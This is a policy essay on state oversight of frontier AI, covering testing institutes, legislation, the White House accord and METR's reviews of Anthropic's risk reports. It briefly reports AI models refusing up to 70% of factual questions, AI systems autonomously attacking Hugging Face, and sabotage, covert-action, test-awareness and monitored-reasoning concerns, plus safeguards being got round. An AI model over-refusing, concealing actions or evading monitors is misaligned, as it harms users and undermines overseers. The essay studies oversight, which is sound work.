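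The plan gives no figure for acceptable risk, though governments have set such figures for other industries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that an industrial hazard should normally add no more than one in 10,000 to a member of the public's annual risk of death. Inspectors can check a chemical plant against such a limit because engineers know roughly how often valves and pumps fail. Nobody has comparable failure rates for a model that might deceive its developer, so a state limit on AI risk would at first be a judgement about which evidence is good enough, expressed as required tests and safeguards. Elected governments have a better claim than companies to make that judgement, though they may not be better informed.

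### What the American and British testers can do now

CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, tests frontier models when companies choose to submit them. It cannot demand a model or stop a release, and a company can withdraw its cooperation at any time. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, too little to assess models reliably and systematically. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on evaluation capacity. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, and the original draft of the Great American AI Act both called for at least $100 million a year for CAISI, and Sexton agrees. OpenAI also wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and fund it properly.

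Other parts of the US government hold the power to stop models. In June 2026 officials used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, the White House outlined its review process to a handful of technology companies but did not publish the details. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking for the details, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them.

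The American government already stops models without published criteria. This strengthens the case for a statute and weakens opponents' usual objection that an examiner with power to stop a model would give the government a dangerous new power. A law could specify who decides, on what evidence and with what right of appeal. But it would constrain the White House only if Congress also limited the older powers. Otherwise a president who disliked the examiner's verdict could still use export controls.

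Britain's AI Security Institute has more people and a clearer scientific role. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million, and it now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). The institute tested Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. A member of the House of Lords said it had found ways round Fable 5's safeguards, in an exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

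The institute could report that weakness but could not make Anthropic fix it. In an April 2026 answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government described the institute's role as building evidence to inform official decisions. The institute also relies on companies to let it in. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. One reason for care is that a company may hesitate to invite a tester that could later ban its product. With a legal right of access, the institute would not have to worry about being refused, but it would probably lose some of the informal cooperation it now enjoys.

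### The House of Commons committee's ten gaps

On 18 November 2026 a committee of British MPs concluded that voluntary cooperation by AI companies was no longer enough. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the AI Security Institute but points out that it is not a regulator. Companies that cooperate only by choice can withhold a new model from the institute until it is public, keep quiet about incidents, and do nothing if the institute disagrees with them about whether a model is safe.

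The committee lists ten gaps in British law and policy. Britain has not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds, gives officials no statutory right of access to models, and has no independent verification of safety claims. It has too few controls on training, containment and internal use before release. Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release or report serious incidents afterwards, and the government has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The remaining gaps concern safeguards for irreversible releases, liability and redress for victims, and protection for whistleblowers.

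Access, verification and the power to stop a model depend on one another. A government that could demand a model but not restrict it would be in the institute's present position, except with a formal right to access. Without access, ministers with the power to stop a model would have to act on rumours or the company's own account.

The committee recommends that the government publish a strategy explaining how existing and new laws will work together. It thinks five approaches may be necessary:

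- targeted laws against known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with remedies
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

Under a duty to prevent harm, the developer would choose its own precautions and answer for them if they proved inadequate, so officials would not need to approve each model as they would under a licence. But punishment comes too late for harm that cannot be undone, so the committee pairs the duty with powers that apply before release.

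Any British power would also have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could keep a model off its own market, as the European Commission can in the EU, but it could not halt training in California or recall a model whose weights anyone can download. When the American order made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide, British ministers could only monitor the situation and talk to Washington. Britain would also need an institution to hold the new powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation in Britain.

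British governments normally have two months to reply formally to such a report, which here means by January 2027. Ministers had already shifted their position somewhat. In a September letter to the committee, Narayan (2026) said only that the "full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. By 12 October, Narayan had told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own technology, and had promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents.

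Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further on 30 November, before the formal reply was due. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for international agreement: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and offered companies the institute's help in evaluating their models. The Budget had put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement gave no separate figure for testing.

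Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that the principles echoed its report. Burnham said that independent experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs" (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne then raised Anthropic's redaction of METR's November study and asked whether the companies would go along with such principles. Burnham answered that some people in the industry had told the government that intervention was needed.

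The guardrails match the committee's list on independent verification and incident reporting, but they do not include a statutory right of access or a power to halt deployment. Burnham offered the companies the institute's services, so for now the companies can still decline.

### Whether governments have the expertise

The most common practical objection is that officials do not understand frontier models well enough to judge them. Companies pay far more than governments, and they release new models every few months. Sexton, who supports vetting, concedes that the US Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. An ignorant examiner could needlessly hold back a useful model, or approve a dangerous one and give the public false confidence.

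The British institute is the best evidence against the broad form of this objection. Within three years of founding it, the government had assembled more than 100 specialists who could test the leading models and find weaknesses in their safeguards. The institute's record is weaker evidence that officials can judge a company's whole risk management system, which it has no power to examine, or decide well under pressure when to stop a model.

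Some of the necessary expertise exists only in government. OpenAI's blueprint lists classified intelligence, secure computing, and knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear defence among the things no private company can replicate. To judge whether a model would help a terrorist group, an evaluator needs to know what such groups can already do. Sexton points out that classified material would be harder for private verifiers to get than for a government agency.

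Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes placing a standing team of examiners inside each developer to review its safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Separate teams would test the models. Testing can reveal that a model has crossed a threshold and the company has done nothing about it, while examiners can learn from the company's records that it never ran the test. Officials who spend months on site would also learn methods that companies do not publish. They might come to share the company's outlook, so the plan requires examiners to rotate and restricts their movement into jobs at the companies.

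Accredited private testers could add capacity. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the government to run short of time rather than competence as the number of models grows, and it would bring in private firms in stages:

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. In each area of risk where officials certify that enough qualified firms exist, a developer faces two examinations, one by the government and one by an accredited firm it chooses.
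3. Two accredited firms examine the developer, one of its own choosing and one assigned by the government.

Even in the last stage, the government would conduct some of the examinations itself so that its staff stayed skilled enough to check the firms' work. It would also make every decision about whether a company's framework was adequate.

Money is the easiest part of the objection to answer. Americans for Responsible Innovation would have developers pay for private examinations through a fund that the regulator controls, and Congress could also charge developers for the government's own examiners. If five developers shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million a year, which is 0.04% of annual revenue for the hypothetical $50 billion company. To help with hiring, OpenAI suggests special rules that would let CAISI recruit quickly at competitive salaries, and temporary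 postings for engineers from outside government.

Speed is a harder problem because a law has to specify what happens when the examiner is late. OpenAI proposes giving CAISI a fixed deadline and letting a developer release its model without penalty if the agency misses it, even for lack of staff or equipment. A company should not have to wait indefinitely because an agency lacks computers. But at CAISI's present budget, missed deadlines could become routine, and the models that most need careful study would be the most likely to be released unexamined. Under Sexton's approval rule, an underfunded agency could instead delay safe models for months.

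OpenAI would make evaluation compulsory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. Without a date or a measure of capacity, Congress could postpone the requirement indefinitely by underfunding the agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants government examinations from the outset, with dedicated funding and hiring powers. Under its plan, examiners would start checking companies sooner, but the first ones would be learning the work while responsible for it.

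## The case for keeping the state's role small

Opponents of a government examiner include the Trump administration, many technology investors and free-market think tanks such as the Cato Institute. They argue that a state able to license or block models would probably misuse the power, and that lawsuits, customers and companies' own promises can provide most of the checks needed.

### Political control

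In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, opposed the licensing proposal by Anderljung and co-authors on grounds of political power. He argued that if only approved organisations may build or fully use the most capable models, those organisations and the governments that supervise them will hold a dangerous advantage over everyone else, and that this advantage will grow as AI becomes more powerful.

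Favouritism is a more ordinary danger. An official who can delay a model can help a friendly company or punish a hostile one without admitting the motive. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "MAGA bogeyman", meaning a hate figure for the president's supporters. Under a licensing law, that president's appointees could decide whether Anthropic may sell its next model. The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that officials already have some such discretion.

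Supporters of an examiner reply that a statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would restrain officials better than the powers they use now. This answers the objection only in part, because a company that wins in court after two months has still been delayed for that long. The risk of delay is greatest where a model needs approval before release, since an official can block it by doing nothing. The risk is smaller with an emergency order that lapses within days unless the government goes to court.

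The argument is weak against disclosure or audit requirements. California's Attorney General cannot use SB 53 to keep a disliked company's model off the market, and in Illinois the company picks its own auditor. Opponents have also largely prevailed on this point in the state legislatures. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contains the shutdown provision that made SB 1047 controversial.

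### Rules written too early

Adam Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues that if governments base policy on hypothetical worst cases, the best cases will never come about. It holds that innovators should be free to try things and that governments should deal with harms as they appear. Rules written before anyone understands a technology may also require the wrong precautions for years.

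The House's AI task force published its principles and ideas for legislation in December 2024. By September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson was telling reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" that work, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

This is a serious objection to licensing, which requires a test that models must pass. An agency that has built its procedures around one test will be slow to adopt another. The objection is much weaker against disclosure and compliance audits, where the company writes the rules and can change them. Dealing with harms as they appear also works badly when nobody can undo the harm. Thierer accepts that some precaution may be right where the threat is immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so the disagreement is partly about whether frontier AI falls under that exception.

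### Large companies and their rivals

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wrote that some people who call for regulation are sincere, but others are executives who would profit from a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source models. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so it also has money at stake. In October 2025 David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

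Regulation could protect large companies from smaller competitors. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year whatever a company's size. That is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. Waiting for a licence adds to the smaller company's disadvantage, because a large company can keep selling its older models while a start-up may have nothing else to sell.

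Legislators can spare small companies by setting a threshold. SB 53's heaviest duties and the Illinois audit apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A licensing law with a similar threshold would also exempt a small company that had built a dangerous model.

The behaviour of the largest companies also no longer fits neatly with the theory that they want licensing to keep out rivals. CSIS notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint instead leaves the decision to release a model with the developer.

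But companies can also capture regulation by weakening it, and disclosure and audit laws are vulnerable to this. An early version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Voluntary arrangements are vulnerable too. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House agreed a voluntary framework with leading AI companies in August 2026 and kept it private, which annoyed smaller laboratories. Small companies can at least read the rules when they are in a published law.

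### Foreign competition

Andreessen also argued that the greatest risk of AI is that China, not the United States, comes to dominate it. The Trump administration has made winning the AI race with China the main aim of its AI policy. On this view, a rule that delays American companies gives Chinese developers time to catch up without making anyone safer.

How much time a company loses to a state rule depends on what the rule delays. An audit or a published policy need not delay anything, since an auditor can read records while the company keeps working. If a company must wait three months to release a model, it loses three months of sales, but it can spend that time developing the next model. An order to stop training would reduce its technical lead more. The argument from competition is therefore strongest against halts to development, weaker against approval before release, and very weak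 against disclosure and audit.

Some rules would help the United States stay ahead. A foreign government that stole a model's weights would immediately gain capabilities that might otherwise take it months or years to develop. Nearly all the laws and frameworks that CSIS compared include security measures, and the administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 uses the word "security" 55 times.

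An agreement with China could also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage, because neither side would have to slow down alone. Trump has rejected calls for such cooperation, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His refusal leaves the competitive pressure in place, which the administration then cites as a reason not to regulate.

### Lawsuits, insurance and customers

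People who favour a small state role say that careless companies already face consequences for their mistakes. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class action over its systems' attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is responsible even if the systems acted autonomously. Customers can punish a company too, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that safety "is how trust is earned".

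Insurance could add a more systematic check. *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), by the founders of AIUC, a start-up that insures and certifies AI products, argues that insurers have good reason to write standards and demand audits because they pay when something goes wrong. They can also charge careless companies more. Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) reports that AIUC developed its own standard with several AI companies and more than 250 executives from large firms. Accountants can now combine certification under this standard with an established examination of a company's security controls. The quarterly technical tests cover AI agents, so they are better suited to helping a business choose a product than to judging the risk of a catastrophe.

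Ordinary lawsuits deter catastrophes poorly because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could spend $300 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to society is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion,

so the precaution is well worth its cost. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected saving is only

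0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million.

A developer that considers only its own money will not take the precaution. Insurance would change this only if someone sold a policy large enough to cover the disaster.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company ran a risk of catastrophe, and that the law require developers to carry insurance. Both measures would make liability more useful, but they would also enlarge the state's role. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants strong liability in addition to regulation.

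Customers notice when a product fails them, but they may miss harm to people who never used it, such as the victims of a biological attack that a model helped someone carry out. Victims who sue have to prove what the company knew and did. Published policies and audit reports would supply some of that evidence, so people who want courts to hold AI companies accountable have a reason to support disclosure and audits.

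### The White House agreement

The administration wants companies to make public promises and the government to act as convenor, rather than licensing AI. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order Trump signed the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

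Trump published the agreement under the title "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*. Duball and the Cato Institute write about a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is almost certainly the same document. Duball describes the same meeting, six companies and four points, and quotes a passage about models hacking other systems that closely matches Mascellino's (2026) account of the accord in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

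The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The text fits on one page, followed by a page of signatures. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that companies should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
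2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The third layer is a limited external review. An outsider judges whether the controls work, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and reports to a committee of the company's own board. Desai (2026), whose company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, correctly points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding reviewer and another a firm that had helped design the controls,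 and both could say they had complied.

An earlier agreement had the same gap. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden, some of which called for outside oversight. The commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but are not among the six companies in the new accord. The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues took effect, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the 2026 text, the six companies accept only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

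The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. When asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could act. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving the public. A signatory that falsely told the public it was keeping these promises might still violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, so a state law of the kind the administration opposes may provide some of the accord's limited enforcement.

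The signatories disagree with the administration about how much the accord settled. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu writes that he treated the matter as finished. Amodei called the accord only "a start". The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg used the same words and said the aim was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This lets them act faster than a legislature, but leaves six large companies to write rules that their smaller rivals may have to follow.

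In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute welcomes the agreement as "in many ways a positive step" and a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Londono adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

It is too early to tell whether the accord has changed what companies do. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors are weak evidence that it has, because Altman's promise to admit evaluators came more than two weeks before the accord was signed.

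### Overriding state laws

The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. The AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended restricting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined further limits on funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws.

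The administration briefly considered a much stricter policy that spring. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then said the White House was studying an order under which such models would reach the public only after they had "been proven safe". The order that Trump signed in June instead set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models. By then CAISI had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CSIS concludes that the administration firmly opposes regulation, but that its opposition has limits when a model's abilities alarm it.

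None of the three routes to an override has removed the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. An executive order cannot repeal a state law and can only tell federal agencies to sue or withhold money. In court, the government would have to show that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, and Congress has passed no frontier AI statute. The government could argue that one state may not regulate a national industry, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, it upheld a California law on pork sales even though most of the farmers affected were in other states.

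At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse. Trump opposed federal legislation, and Johnson called consensus "elusive". The Great American AI Act would override many state laws, but it is still a discussion draft.

Supporters of an override reasonably argue that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. But the three state laws on frontier models share most of their core duties. They differ on how quickly companies must report incidents, and only Illinois requires an outside audit. OpenAI has proposed that Congress write the recent and pending state laws into a federal one, an approach Khan (2026), in *Markup*, describes as "reverse federalism". Companies would then have a single set of rules that keeps the duties the states have created.

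The worry about locking in mistakes also counts against a federal override of state laws. If nobody yet knows which rules work, it helps to have several states try different ones, and CSIS argues that Congress should learn from these experiments instead of treating them as obstacles. An override would not necessarily shrink government's role either, since the Great American AI Act would require audits, which California and New York do not.

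## Whether outsiders can check safety claims: what the published reviews found

The White House accord, the Illinois audit and Anthropic's policy all rely on outsiders being able to tell a sound safety claim from a weak one. The fullest public record of outsiders trying to do this comes from an exchange of tests between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since then.

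| Published | What the outsiders examined | What they could see | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Released models from OpenAI and Anthropic | The models, with some safeguards relaxed | Weaknesses in both companies' models |
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal evidence, answers from staff | Risk low; three significant flaws in the argument |
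| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other internal material | Risk very low but not negligible; several weak subclaims |
| May 2026 | Risk from automated research, February 2026 report | The report and some private material | Risk very low; the report's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Risk from misaligned models, August 2026 report | The internal version of the report only | Doubts about the methodology |
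| November 2026 | Risk from automated research, August 2026 report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk low; warning threshold plausibly crossed |

### Rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with simulated misuse, but thought OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as its own or better. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. OpenAI said GPT-5, which it had released that month, already did better in several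 areas where its older models were weak.

So competitors can find faults in each other's products. But a review of a risk report starts with the company's argument for why its models are safe, and the monitoring and procedures behind that argument, and neither company examined these in the other.

### The first review of a risk report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is a trial version of the reports that Anthropic's policy might later require. "Sabotage" here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low because the models were unreliable at very complex tasks, could not dependably conceal their actions during such tasks, and were unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

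METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. The reviewers worked from 20 August to late October. Anthropic gave them the unredacted report, a critique by one of its internal teams, sample data from its tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a higher threshold. They could also question staff and ask Apollo Research what it had seen when it tested an early version of the model.

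METR graded its objections by how much they mattered. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, a significant one cast real doubt on a particular claim, and a critical one would probably have changed the conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. METR found no critical issues.

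The most productive part of the review was a checklist of the assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. METR asked Anthropic to confirm or correct each one. One assumption concerned the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic's staff and monitoring systems check for signs of trouble. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the reasoning becomes weaker evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic first answered that its training had done this only to a negligible degree. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the degree might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report.

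Anthropic had not caught this mistake about its own training until an outsider's question brought it to light. But METR depended on the company to investigate honestly. It had planned to compare the company's answers with the accounts of employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had interviewed one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power it had used to train Opus 4 than earlier models. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

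### Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6

In its second review of a sabotage report in March 2026, METR reached a similar verdict on a more capable model. It had an unredacted version of the report, its own measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete, and preliminary results from several unreleased tests (METR, 2026).

METR's main disagreement was over Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and concluded that more like it might remain undetected. It also thought several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments, and recommended investigating more deeply whether the model recognised when it was being tested.

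Anthropic revised the report during the review and sent a new version on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions and recommends reading its review of the first. This is sensible, because a review of the corrected version alone would not show how well the company had reasoned without help.

### A missing answer counted as a no

METR's May 2026 review of the February risk report is the clearest case of a reviewer accepting a company's conclusion but rejecting its evidence. The conclusion was that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and the evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's own staff used the model.

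METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing of the questions could have influenced the replies. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

Anthropic had also summarised the results in a way that counted one missing answer to a question as a no. In a large survey this would hardly matter, but in a small one it can. Suppose 20 employees, chosen at random, answer whether a model could do a researcher's job, and all 20 say no. The highest share of all staff who might say yes, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that solves

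(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05,

which is about 14%. If one of the 20 left the question blank and would have said yes, the limit rises to about 22%. These figures are invented, but they show how a single answer can shift the result by half as much again.

METR had a deeper objection to the structure of the argument, which was that Anthropic focused on whether a model could fully automate research and so missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before then. This speedup could also add to the danger, because a company might develop models with hazardous abilities before it was prepared for them.

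METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields. Based on the evidence in the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

Anthropic then planned changes to the public report, and METR wrote an updated review to cover them. METR's recommendations included larger surveys with more detailed answer options, and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

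### The August report and the twofold speed-up

Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models far more capable than Opus 4.6. Its section on misalignment concentrates on Mythos 5 and another model, which the company calls Model 2. The section argues, among other things, that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own AI model, so its review cannot count as an outside opinion.

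Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed that section for METR in October. They had only the internal report, so they could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence but could not verify the evidence itself. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, headed a discussion of the review by noting that METR had questioned the report's methodology. The company can also correct the reviewer in these reviews. Anthropic's comments on the draft led METR to make small changes in wording and improve one of its own methods.

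METR had much more information when it reviewed the section on automated research, because Anthropic gave it the private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. On 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The threshold was twice the pace of progress before AI began to accelerate it. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in August that it had not met the threshold, although it was less confident of this than before. The public version said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

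The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

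METR has the stronger argument here. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so by saying only that the figure was below the threshold, Anthropic gave the public a false impression of how far below it was. The public statement was not false, and Anthropic did admit that it was less confident. But a reader of the private version would have learned that the company might already have crossed the threshold.

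The policy Anthropic adopted in February required external review only for models past this threshold, so the company's own estimate helped decide whether it had to let anyone check that estimate. Anthropic invited METR anyway, and the difference between the two versions became public only because it did.

However, METR did not publish its judgement about the models of 15 July until 16 weeks after that date. A company that has doubled its pace makes as much progress in 16 weeks as it used to make in 32.

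### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a larger study on the same day, measuring how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October, about half a year's work for one person. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

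Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The team saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves. It also learned when each model had become available to most employees, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and gradable answers. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how quickly that number rose before and after October 2025.

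| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval in the main analysis understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how difficult the tests are. When METR varied the assumption about difficulty, the estimate ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

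The figure of 1.4 also has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored below their true ability, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do, which would mean the lower figure understates its progress.

Even so, the study added evidence that outsiders could not have gathered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of released models alone were consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. Including the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they seem unlikely to have simply found what they were looking for.

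The interviews helped METR interpret the numbers. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster pace. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Faster programming does not speed up a training run, and many extra experiments may lead nowhere.

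METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff described early signs that AI might soon contribute on its own to the most important parts of model training, but it could not yet do so in a highly significant way.

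### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much the company's algorithms had improved, and details of its forecasts and bottlenecks. METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

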